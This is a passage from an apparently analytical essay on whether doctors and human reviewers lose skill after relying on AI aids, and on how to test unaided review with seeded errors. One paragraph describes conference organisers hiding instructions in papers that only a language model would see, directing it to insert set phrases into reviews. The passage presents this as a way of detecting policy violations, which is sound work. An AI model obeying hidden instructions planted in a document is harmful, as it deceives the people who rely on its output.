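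Unrecorded differences between the patients are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before and 40% after, so no adjustment could fully account for a change in the mix of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for American gastroenterologists, considers differences between the patients a major concern and adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

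The extra procedures might also have tired the doctors or made them hurry, a possibility Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raises in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of procedures counted nearly doubled, but the counts leave out screening colonoscopies. The doctors were doing fewer of those, so their total workload may have grown much less, which weakens the objection.

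Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, and they list this among the study's limitations. They therefore can't tell whether doctors spent less time looking on the days without AI or looked just as long and saw less.

The researchers defend the result by arguing that three months is too short for the skills of such experienced doctors to change much by themselves. That is reasonable, but it also makes it hard to believe that AI eroded those skills in the same three months. The analysed records contain only about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor. Missed practice is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors did 648 diagnostic procedures without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first.

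If AI did cause the fall, a change of habit or effort seems more likely than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy video when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI to mark polyps might keep waiting when it is off. But the experiment measured people while the AI was on, so it can't show that the habit persists.

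van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably spots polyps, a doctor may sensibly spend less attention on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the lining or judging which growths matter. On this view, the change is harmful only if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong, so they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Yet the Polish doctors already worked without AI in nearly half of their later procedures. If dependence caused the fall, that much practice did not prevent it, at least in the first three months.

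Another objection is that the doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per procedure before AI and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are larger or more abnormal growths that are closer to becoming cancer. The total number of adenomas per procedure did not fall significantly either. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays the criticism that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

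The total count is weak support for that criticism. It fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 per procedure, almost exactly in proportion to the detection rate. The drop missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the count varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the interval around "no change" runs from about a 50% decrease to a 50% increase. A less attentive doctor would probably miss small growths first. The result is therefore compatible with dependence, but it does not show how much the missed adenomas would have mattered to patients.

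The fall was also much larger among women. The five women did about a quarter of the procedures, and their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's procedures account for roughly two-thirds of the overall drop. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and differences like this often appear by chance when researchers divide a small group several ways.

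| Centre | Before AI | After, without AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 points |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 points |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 points |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 points |

The two centres with the highest starting rates fell furthest. Some of that could be regression to the mean, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. A centre that has an unusually good autumn will usually look worse in winter. The real margin of error is probably wider than the published one because the result depends so much on a few doctors and centres. The regression allowed doctors to have different usual rates, but it estimated a single AI effect for all of them.

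In their reply to van de Sande and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials with control conditions and careful attention to changes over time. Detection at the 97 American control facilities changed by less than a point on average, but that average is a poor guide to how detection would have changed at four Polish clinics in the winter when national screening stopped.

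### Three years in Japan

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. Doctors worked in both. The researchers matched patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it, which left 2,356 in each group.

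The researchers classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before AI was introduced, and as low detectors otherwise. In procedures without AI, the high detectors maintained a higher detection rate, and the low detectors showed no significant change. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal.

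The analysis used cumulative sums, which are running scores that rise when doctors find adenomas more often than a reference rate and fall when they find them less often. With a reference rate of 25%, for example, each procedure with an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one without subtracts 0.25. Slow trends are easier to see this way than in a list of monthly percentages. But if a doctor's rate slips from 40% to 32%, the score still rises, only more slowly, so readers have to look at the slope.

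The study's main weakness here is that it looked for a decline within the period after AI arrived. If doctors adjusted their habits within the first few weeks, as the Polish result would imply, the loss would appear as a low starting point rather than a downward trend. Matching patients with and without AI doesn't solve this, because the same doctors examined both groups and had all used the software.

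Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* that three years is also long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Such improvement could hide dependence, and the study they criticize had no control group that had never used AI to separate the two.

In February 2026, Henry and East challenged the study on different grounds in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas, more high-grade ones (those with the most abnormal cells) and more invasive cancers in the group without AI. They suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. That harm would occur while doctors were using AI, so it isn't evidence of dependence. But if Henry and East are right, a steady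 adenoma detection rate may not mean that a doctor is working well.

In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team confirmed the figures of 4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas and 1.8% against 0.7% for cancers. They argued that the absolute numbers were small and that the cancers, which averaged about 2 cm across, were too big for a doctor to overlook because of a box elsewhere on the screen. They thought it more likely that patients in the two groups differed in some way the matching did not capture. The share of patients with any advanced growth was similar, at 4.7% without AI and 4.1% with it (p = 0.39).

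The counts in the reply weaken the challenge further. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. With 2,356 patients in each group, the rates are nearly equal, at 3.4 and 3.1 per hundred patients. The published percentages fit these counts only if they are shares of all the growths found, about 1,700 without AI and somewhere near 2,400 with it. When the software helps doctors find more small growths, the dangerous ones become a smaller share of the total even if doctors find just as many of them.

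This does not fully explain the difference in cancers, of which there were 31 without AI and 16 with it. A simple per-patient comparison gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is much weaker evidence than the reported 0.001 but still enough to justify re-examining the difference in a larger study.

### Before, during and after AI in Norway

The Norwegian trial by Pedersen and colleagues comes closest to a full withdrawal test. Thirteen doctors at three clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, meaning they had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 procedures per phase, and the experienced ones averaged about 180 with AI, far more than the exposure recorded in Poland.

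The trial measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 mm or larger. Norway's national quality registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue. It includes polyps that are not adenomas, leaves out adenomas smaller than 5 mm, and relies on the doctor's estimate of size.

Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The odds ratio comparing the period after AI with the period before it was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that means anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. A lasting loss as large as the 6 points in Poland would be slightly outside that range, but a loss of 3 or 4 points would be well within it.

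Even this interval may be too narrow, because it depends on only six people.

| Experienced doctor | Before AI | With AI | After removal | Procedures after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.1% | 34.3% | 28.5% | 260 |
| B | 37.3% | 35.0% | 38.3% | 107 |
| C | 11.6% | 13.0% | 9.4% | 117 |
| D | 28.6% | 20.5% | 25.1% | 255 |
| E | 14.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 47 |
| F | 29.4% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 259 |

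Three doctors' rates fell and three rose, with changes ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 13. The average change, with each doctor weighted equally, was a gain of about half a point, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way. This estimate is rough because doctor E's apparent large gain comes from only 47 procedures.

The trial was also too small for its aim, which was an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. Pedersen and colleagues planned for 688 procedures per phase in each experience group, while the sample-size formula given earlier requires about 1,370. They later enlarged the trial, but the experienced group still did only 1,045 to 1,088 procedures per phase.

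The mix of patients also changed. The share of the experienced doctors' patients having follow-up examinations after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% before AI was introduced to 8.0% after it was removed. Doctors find polyps in about half of such patients, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by about 0.8 points, most of the 1.1-point drop. The odds ratio of 0.93 is not adjusted for it, because the researchers included a factor in their patient-adjusted analysis only if it seemed to matter by itself. The phase of the trial did not, so they left it out.

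It may also matter that AI did not help the experienced doctors, whose detection rate was slightly lower with it than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the tool, and some doctors disliked its sound signal or tired of false alarms. People who pay little attention to an assistant are unlikely to become dependent on it, so the trial is better evidence about doctors who got little from AI than about doctors who relied on it heavily.

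The seven less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, finding a polyp of at least 5 mm in 39.5% of procedures with it, compared with 31.9% before. After AI was removed, the rate was still above its starting level, at 36.3%, mostly because doctors with higher starting rates did a larger share of the procedures. Three of the doctors with lower starting rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in this last phase. Comparing each doctor with their own earlier rate removes nearly all of the gain (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

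### Intermittent use and complete removal

The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors lost it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think this may explain the different results, because regular use might weaken unaided detection, which might then recover once the software is removed.

Intermittent use might be worse than complete removal because a doctor who had AI yesterday and will have it again tomorrow has little reason to rebuild old habits today, and any recovery on one day may be undone the next. Complete removal gives the doctor time to readjust, so averaging over the whole period can hide an early loss. The experienced Norwegian doctors did about 174 procedures each after removal. If they had started 6 points down and recovered as quickly as the temporary part of the earlier recovery curve (*k* = 50), their average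 shortfall would have been only 1.7 points, too small for the trial to detect.

A reviewer whose checker works on only some documents is in the position of the Polish doctors, while one whose employer cancels the contract for the checker is in the position of the Norwegian doctors. An employer would need to know which situation it faced, because a good result after complete removal does not show that reviewers work well on the occasional day when the system is down.

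The Japanese study complicates this explanation. Its doctors also alternated between working with and without AI for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. Either intermittent use doesn't always do harm, or the harm came too early for the analysis to detect.

| | Poland | Japan | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided work | On days between AI days | In rooms without AI | After complete removal |
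| Comparison | Same doctors before AI | Trend after AI arrived | Same doctors before AI |
| Outcome | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Period | Six months | Three years | November 2021 to June 2025 |
| Never-assisted control | None | None | None |
| Result | Fall of 6.0 points | No decline | Fall of 1.1 points, could be chance |

The Polish and Norwegian results may differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find more adenomas smaller than 10 mm, including those of 5 mm or less. If doctors come to rely on the software to find the smallest growths, they will miss those growths without it, and the Norwegian measure excludes most of them. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which fits this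 explanation. The starting rates of 28.4% and 28.3% are nearly identical by coincidence, since they count different things.

Chance could account for much of the remaining difference between the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish odds ratio of 0.69 and the Norwegian one of 0.93 each have a wide margin of error, and a direct comparison of the two gives a p-value of about 0.07. The studies also used different software in different countries, so even a clear difference between their results would not show that the pattern of removal caused it.

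Both before-and-after studies also have a fixed order and no control group. A decline with another cause could be mistaken for dependence in the Polish study, while improvement with another cause could hide dependence in the Norwegian trial, which ran for more than three years.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, but a crossover in which every doctor eventually uses AI would have the same gap. A better trial would randomly assign clinics to three groups: one that never has AI, one that has it on random days, and one that has it for several months and then loses it completely. Comparing the groups' unaided detection each month would estimate dependence under both intermittent and complete removal. The American veterans' study had most of the elements of such a trial, including control facilities, but it did not measure unaided work at the facilities with AI. Dominitz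 and colleagues describe the question of deskilling as undetermined.

### Other expert fields

There is almost no evidence from radiology, pathology and other specialties. Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 for studies of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic work, in any specialty, and found only the Polish study directly measuring unaided performance after exposure to AI. The radiology experiments in the review mostly test over-reliance, meaning whether doctors follow wrong advice while the AI is present. The review is not exhaustive. One person selected the studies, and it does not discuss the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June.

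Researchers have studied trainees a little more. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors who had learned colonoscopy with or without AI, and reported better quality measures later for those who had trained with it. People who learn a skill with AI have no earlier unaided skill to lose, so we can learn little about experts from this study.

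The nearest equivalent outside medicine is the patent lawyer experiment mentioned earlier, in which an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later unaided work. Lawyers drafting a patent have time to read what the assistant wrote and learn from it. A box around a polyp shows the doctor where to look but not why, and the doctor has only a few seconds before the camera moves on.

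## The case against removing help from working reviewers

No published study appears to have measured how accurately professional raters or code reviewers work alone after a period with AI help. Rani and colleagues measured unaided judgment after AI use, but their participants were members of the public judging news. *Human-AI Complementarity* compares raters' accuracy with and without an AI fact-checking assistant, but not their accuracy after losing it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected an AI's labels on emissions tables. Errors in the first three tables made little difference to how they handled the next seven, but the AI's suggestions stayed on the screen throughout. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) collects accounts from developers who review AI-written code and describe a heavier load and poorer submissions, but nobody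 scored their reviews.

The classroom design may not work for working reviewers. If they do badly without AI help on live work, they pass errors to whoever relies on it, whereas a student who does badly in an unaided test gets a low mark. The conditions of live work can also distort the result.

### Errors that reach users

Suppose reviewers assess 1,000 AI-written answers to patients' questions about medicines, and 5% of them, or 50, are faulty. With an AI checker, the reviewers catch 90% of the faulty answers, so 5 reach patients. If detection falls to 75% in the unaided phase, an average of 12.5 reach patients, which is 7.5 more.

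A useful test would need far more than 1,000 answers. Suppose reviewers who have lost the checker catch 75% of errors and a never-assisted control group catches 81%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that 6-point difference requires about 744 faulty answers per group, or nearly 15,000 live answers. Compared with letting everyone use the checker, the group that lost it would let through about 112 more errors and the control group about 67 more. Patients would be exposed to all of these extra errors, although the researchers only want to measure the 6-point difference due to dependence.

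The missed errors also enter the records as correct. If reviewers accept all 950 sound answers, the faulty share of accepted answers rises from 0.5% with the checker to 1.3% without it. AI developers often train their systems on human approvals. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that careless approvals could teach a system to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then scrutinise the output even less. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this predicted feedback loop.

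Errors in training data are probably easier to manage than errors in advice to patients, because an employer can label the reviews from the unaided phase and leave them out of the data. Advice is much harder to take back once a patient has followed it.

### When withholding help can be justified

Withholding an aid is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether it helps. The Polish clinics could switch their software on and off by date because they were still testing it. Once good evidence shows that an aid helps a group of reviewers, withholding it from them harms people who probably never agreed to take part in the test.

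An employer can reduce that harm by having a second reviewer use the checker to review everything before release. If the second reviewer catches 90% of the 12.5 remaining errors, 1.25 reach patients, fewer than in normal work. A 90% catch rate is optimistic, since the errors one person misses tend to be hard for the next person to catch too. The first reviewer might also be less careful, knowing that someone else will look.

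Another justification is that working unaided preserves skills. Gan and Gan report that in 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal flights as well as training, because constant use of automation does not maintain manual skills. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Whether unaided practice is worthwhile depends on how often the checker fails. In the example, reviewers miss 7.5 more errors when they review 1,000 answers without the checker. If that practice raised their unaided detection rate by 6 percentage points, they would catch 7.5 more errors in 2,500 answers reviewed during outages. An employer that expects to review fewer than 2,500 answers during outages would do more harm than good by requiring the practice, unless reviewers can practice on material that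 nobody will use.

Reviewers could instead record their own verdict on each item and then see the checker's flags, as in the FDA's method without a washout. Six radiologists read chest X-rays this way in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*. On live work, this would give an unaided score, and reviewers would still have the checker's help when making their final decisions.

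Requiring reviewers to judge every item before they see the flags takes longer and changes what they practise. Reviewers who work this way may never become dependent, so their scores would be weak evidence about colleagues who see the flags first. An employer could limit both problems by requiring a first verdict on only a small random share of items.

### Reviewers who know they are being tested

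Being watched can change how experts work. *A25 MEASURING THE OBSERVER (HAWTHORNE) EFFECT ON ADENOMA DETECTION RATES* (Taghiakbari, Coman and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors at one Canadian centre found adenomas in 39.4% of colonoscopies when a research assistant observed and filmed them, and in 28.3% when nobody did. This is a conference abstract, and the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients may explain some of the 11-point gap. Even half that gap would nearly offset the 6-point fall in Poland.

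A control group under the same observation doesn't fully solve the problem. If reviewers with a checker have started reading less carefully, being watched may make them read carefully again for the day and hide the dependence the test is meant to detect. The control group hasn't developed that habit, so being watched would improve its reading less.

Reviewers may also slow down for a test. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, which covers 31,780 procedures, each extra minute that doctors took to withdraw the camera was associated with higher odds of finding an adenoma. That time includes removing any polyps, but doctors who inspected for longer when there were no polyps to remove also tended to have higher detection rates. These links are observational, but they suggest that a reviewer who has lost some skill could make up for it by taking longer. Researchers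 would then need to record time as well as accuracy, as Wu and colleagues did with their puzzles.

If reviewers can choose their own items, they can raise their scores without reviewing any better. Suppose they catch 90% of errors with help, but without it catch 95% of the errors in easy reports and 55% in the rest. If half of all reports are easy, and errors are equally common in both kinds, they would catch 75% overall without help, a fall of 15 points. If 70% of the reports they choose are easy, they would catch 83%, and the test would show a fall of only 7 points.

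Some people will use other AI tools during the unaided phase. The best evidence that experts do this comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference whose reviewers are themselves researchers. For 2026, the organisers assigned a policy banning language models to some reviewers, all of whom had asked for it or said they would accept it. They then hid instructions in each paper that only a language model would see, telling it to include two specific phrases in the review. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 506 reviewers using a model in 795 reviews.

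Those reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews by people who were allowed some AI use, so the rate among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The method works only when someone gives the paper to a model and copies out the result, and it was publicly known for most of the review period.

In the business-problem experiment by Cruces and colleagues, an estimated 13% of the control group used AI without being given it. The researchers looked for signs such as emojis and sudden jumps in word count after someone had left the page. If a group of reviewers had a real unaided detection rate of 75%, and 13% of them secretly used an AI tool that raised their rate to 90%, the group would score about 77%. That would hide a third of a 6-point dependence if nobody in the control group did the same.

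### Experts who will not work without AI

Some experts don't want to take part in tests that remove AI. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays experienced open-source developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly allows or forbids AI on each task and compares how long the tasks take. In a round that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR found that more people than before declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours alone. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

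METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits, but both margins of error include no effect. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because the developers and tasks with most to gain from AI were missing from the data. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some developers off. METR believes this selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, so its account does not show that experts in general refuse to work without AI.

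Selection like that in METR's study could also distort a test of dependence, although METR measured speed, and wanting to keep a fast tool is not a sign of lost skill. Suppose that, because of earlier help, 10 of 40 reviewers would score 15 points lower and the other 30 would score 3 points lower, an average drop of 6 points. If 8 of the 10 most dependent refuse to take part, the average drop among the remaining 32 is 3.75 points.

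If reviewers decline before random assignment, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it describes only the kind of people who agree to take part. If they instead drop out after learning that they will lose the checker, the groups may no longer be comparable. Liu and colleagues' first experiment lost far more people from one group than from the other.

METR is considering shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. An employer could also make participation compulsory, but forcing people to work without AI can affect how hard they try. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two such reactions. In compensatory rivalry, people without AI try harder to show that they can manage, which would hide dependence. In resentful demoralisation, they try less because they feel deprived, which would look like dependence. An employer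 would struggle to tell how much of each reaction was present.

### No baseline, no peers and no answer key

In the running example, estimating dependence required a baseline and a control group, and many workplaces can no longer provide either. Someone hired last year to check chatbot answers may have had an AI checker from the first day. That person would have no earlier unaided score, and an unaided test today would measure their skill only after they had used AI help.

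Reviewers who have never had AI help are also becoming rare. *Level Up!* describes a mid-sized company where managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review rose just as much, and AI review largely replaced human review. Anyone there who still reviewed without AI would be a poor control, because people who refuse a tool that everyone else uses probably differ from their colleagues in other ways.

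Without a baseline or a control group, researchers can only compare aided with unaided work. For the medicine answers, that comparison shows a 15-point drop in detection, of which dependence accounts for only 6 points. A company could still randomly assign new staff to start with or without the checker. That would measure the checker's effect on people learning the job, but not on experts.

Even that subtraction requires knowing which items are faulty, and live work may have no reliable answer key. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* journals. One expert decided whether a criticism by GPT-5.2 was valid by "using Claude Code", an AI coding tool. Another thought an AI reviewer was probably right about a problem in some code, but had not read all the code and could not be certain. Both are reasonable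 ways for a busy scientist to work, but neither provides an independent answer for scoring a test.

Using the checker's verdicts as the answer key can make dependence look worse than it is. Suppose there are 100 faulty reports and the checker catches 90. Reviewers who follow it catch the same 90. Working alone, they catch 68 of those 90 and 7 of the 10 that the checker missed, so their detection rate falls from 90% to 75%. Scored against the checker's verdicts, the rate appears to fall from 100% to 76%, and the 7 errors that only the reviewers found count as false alarms.

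Agreement among reviewers is not a safe substitute if they have all seen the same AI output. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of subjective labelling tasks, all five annotators agreed on 8% of items without AI help and on 38% when the AI's suggested labels were already highlighted. Some of that agreement may be an improvement, but five people who accept the same suggestion have not given five independent opinions. This also complicates the worry about training data, because unaided labels may contain more mistakes but still help reveal errors that the AI and its users share.

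### What counts as unaided review

It isn't obvious what a reviewer of AI output should do when working alone. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but found this frustrating and impossible to finish.

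On reflection, they suggested other approaches. Some would focus on answers with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to make more mistakes. Others would focus on students who would fail because of a wrong mark, or pick the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

These strategies would produce very different scores on a withdrawal test. A reviewer with perfect judgment who has time to regrade 30 of the 82 answers will find about 37% of the errors, if the errors are spread evenly. A colleague with weaker judgment who correctly guesses where the AI goes wrong might find more. A low score could therefore mean that a reviewer has lost the ability to grade, or that they grade well but spend their time on the wrong answers.

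Researchers also have to decide which AI to remove. If they remove the AI's marks, the task becomes ordinary grading, which these experts had done before. If they remove only a second system that flags doubtful marks, reviewers still see a suggested answer that may sway them. Reviewers in the running example face the second situation, because the reports they check will always come from an AI. Someone might do well at one task and badly at the other, so researchers can't tell from a test of the first whether the person is ready for the second.

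The experiment by Faas and colleagues was a design workshop that did not measure accuracy, and its participants had little or no experience of grading with AI. One said that the layout of the answers made them fall back into old grading habits. People who check AI grades every week would probably stop regrading everything, which could lower their score on a grading test without making them worse at their current job.

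### Whether unaided accuracy matters at all

A further objection is that some work is nearly impossible without the tool, so performance without it is irrelevant. A good example is proofs written in Lean, a language in which people or AI systems state and prove mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel verifies each step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in his slides, *Lean*, that users need to trust only this kernel, and that several independent versions of it exist.

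In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results, with 249 pages of text and a Lean proof of each result. If mathematicians had to check the formal proofs line by line without Lean, their accuracy would collapse. The drop would show that Lean is useful, not that the mathematicians had lost any skill, since hardly anyone could ever do this by hand. They also have little reason to prepare for doing it, because anyone who can read the file can run Lean's kernel on it again.

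But noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, notes that a person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it is the question that matters. Lean can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. For instance, when Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, it gives 0. A theorem that concludes "*n* − 5 is at least 0" therefore seems to establish that *n* is at least 5, but in Lean it is true of every natural number. A mathematician who never reads formal statements carefully could lose the ability to notice this problem, which Lean's kernel would not catch.

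Unaided accuracy also matters more when a tool is less reliable, because the tool can fail, drift away from the work it is meant to check, or share that work's errors. Gan and Gan simulated organisations that cut back on their reviewers' practice as their checker improved. The simulated checker was unavailable about a fifth of the time.

| Share of errors missed | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
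|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| When it first fails after long use | 25.0% | 78.5% |
| Average during interruptions | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Average over all periods | 15.0% | 8.8% |

The organisation with the stronger checker does better overall but much worse during interruptions. An employer that cares only about total errors could reasonably accept this, but one that must catch most errors every day, such as a hospital, could not, and would need to know how accurate its reviewers are without help. These results come from a model, and the case for maintaining unaided skill would be much weaker if the checker failed only one day in a thousand.

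Drift is sometimes obvious. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean may break in the next. People usually find out at once because the file no longer passes. A checker for written reports can drift unnoticed if the reports begin to cover subjects it handles badly, because it will still flag some passages and approve others.

Shared errors are just as hard to see. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a second AI model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. In Lean, independent kernels protect against a bug in any one of them, but they all accept a valid proof of a badly written statement. Lean's website describes a project in which AI contributors write and review the code while humans direct the work, so a misunderstanding of what a statement should mean could survive both writing and review.

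A withdrawal test is most relevant to a failure that everyone knows about, because reviewers then work alone. When a checker drifts or makes the same error as the work it is checking, reviewers are still using it and have no particular reason to doubt it. To catch the mistake, they need both the skill to recognise it and the willingness to disagree with the checker, and an unaided test can measure only the skill.

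## Testing experts with planted errors outside live work

Most of the harm from removing a checker comes from doing it on live work. An employer can instead give reviewers a separate batch of cases that nobody will use. Some of these cases contain seeded errors, which are errors planted in otherwise verified material, so the researchers know exactly which items are faulty. If a reviewer misses one, no patient or customer is harmed.

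Researchers can also plant as many errors as they need. For the medicine answers, finding 744 faulty ones per group meant reading nearly 15,000 live answers. Researchers could instead write 744 faulty answers and mix them with 744 sound ones, so each group would read about 1,500.

### What Gan and Gan would measure

Gan and Gan set out the most detailed proposal for such a test. The employer first names the errors reviewers must be able to catch and decides what information they would still have without the checker. The test cases should resemble the work reviewers would face if the checker failed. For example, if the checker is likely to fail because reports have shifted to new subjects, a test on familiar subjects will give scores that are too high. Every case must be new to the reviewers, and independent judges must have decided beforehand whether it is sound. Reviewers judge some cases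 with the checker and some without, and researchers count both missed errors and false alarms.

The results go into a model in which independent sources of evidence add up, once d′ is squared:

d′² with the checker = untrained ability + expertise + what the checker adds

Untrained ability is the d′² of people without the specialist training. Expertise is whatever a reviewer's unaided d′² has above that.

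Suppose reviewers working alone catch 50% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound items. Their d′ is z(0.50) − z(0.05), or 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the checker they catch 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 2.993. The squared values are 2.71 and 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If untrained people have a squared d′ of 0.25, the reviewers' expertise accounts for the other 2.46.

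An employer can convert a target detection rate into units of expertise. To catch 90% of errors when working alone, with the false-alarm rate still at 5%, reviewers need a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. That takes 8.31 units of expertise, 3.4 times what these reviewers have. The detection figures come from a simulated organisation whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They have not yet tried the protocol on real reviewers.

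Gan and Gan would also score the checker by itself on the same cases. In the example, its d′² should be 6.25. If reviewers using it reached only 7.5 instead of 8.96, the shortfall of about 1.5 would arise either because the checker's evidence overlaps with the reviewers' own or because the reviewers don't make full use of its output. A checker that gives only a yes or a no also loses some information. Repeating the checker's solo test on cases from current work would reveal drift.

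### How much skill survives between tests

Repeated tests can then estimate how fast expertise fades. If *y* is a reviewer's expertise at one test, the model predicts that at the next it will be:

next *y* = *q* × *y* + *u*

Here *q* is the share that survives from one period to the next, and *u* is what practice and training add. In the simulation, *q* is 0.85. Reviewers who start with 2.46 units and get no practice have 2.09 left after one period, and would catch about 45% of errors instead of 50%. If a retest found 2.30 units instead, practice would have added about 0.2. Gan and Gan don't say how long a period is, so the 15% loss should not be read as a yearly rate.

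The decline in d′ after one period without practice, only about 0.12, is very hard to detect. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to show that a reviewer is far below the 2.93 needed for the 90% target. But the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35. Each test would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases to give an 80% chance of detecting the decline in a single reviewer.

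| Test of one reviewer | Standard error of d′ |
|---|---|
| 100 faulty and 100 sound cases | 0.25 |
| 400 faulty and 100 sound cases | 0.22 |
| 100 faulty and 400 sound cases | 0.16 |

Extra sound cases help more than extra faulty ones because a reviewer who raises few false alarms gives researchers few to count. With 100 sound cases and a 5% false-alarm rate, the estimate is based on about five false alarms. Sound cases may also take less work to prepare, since nobody has to invent an error for them.

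Waiting longer between tests helps more. After four periods without practice, reviewers in the model would catch about 34% of errors, and around 580 cases of each kind per test would be enough to detect the fall. That is still weeks of work for one person, so researchers would have to pool results across many reviewers.

### Experts who saw planted AI mistakes

Experts have already taken a related planted-error test. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated everything alone. In a second round, they saw an AI judge's score and reasoning for each aspect, said how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The instructions warned that the assistant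 could be wrong but did not mention that scores had been changed.

The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the AI scores that were about right, a d′ of roughly 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors when the score was off by two points, 41% at three and 55% at four. So a catch rate means little unless researchers also report how hard the planted errors were to spot.

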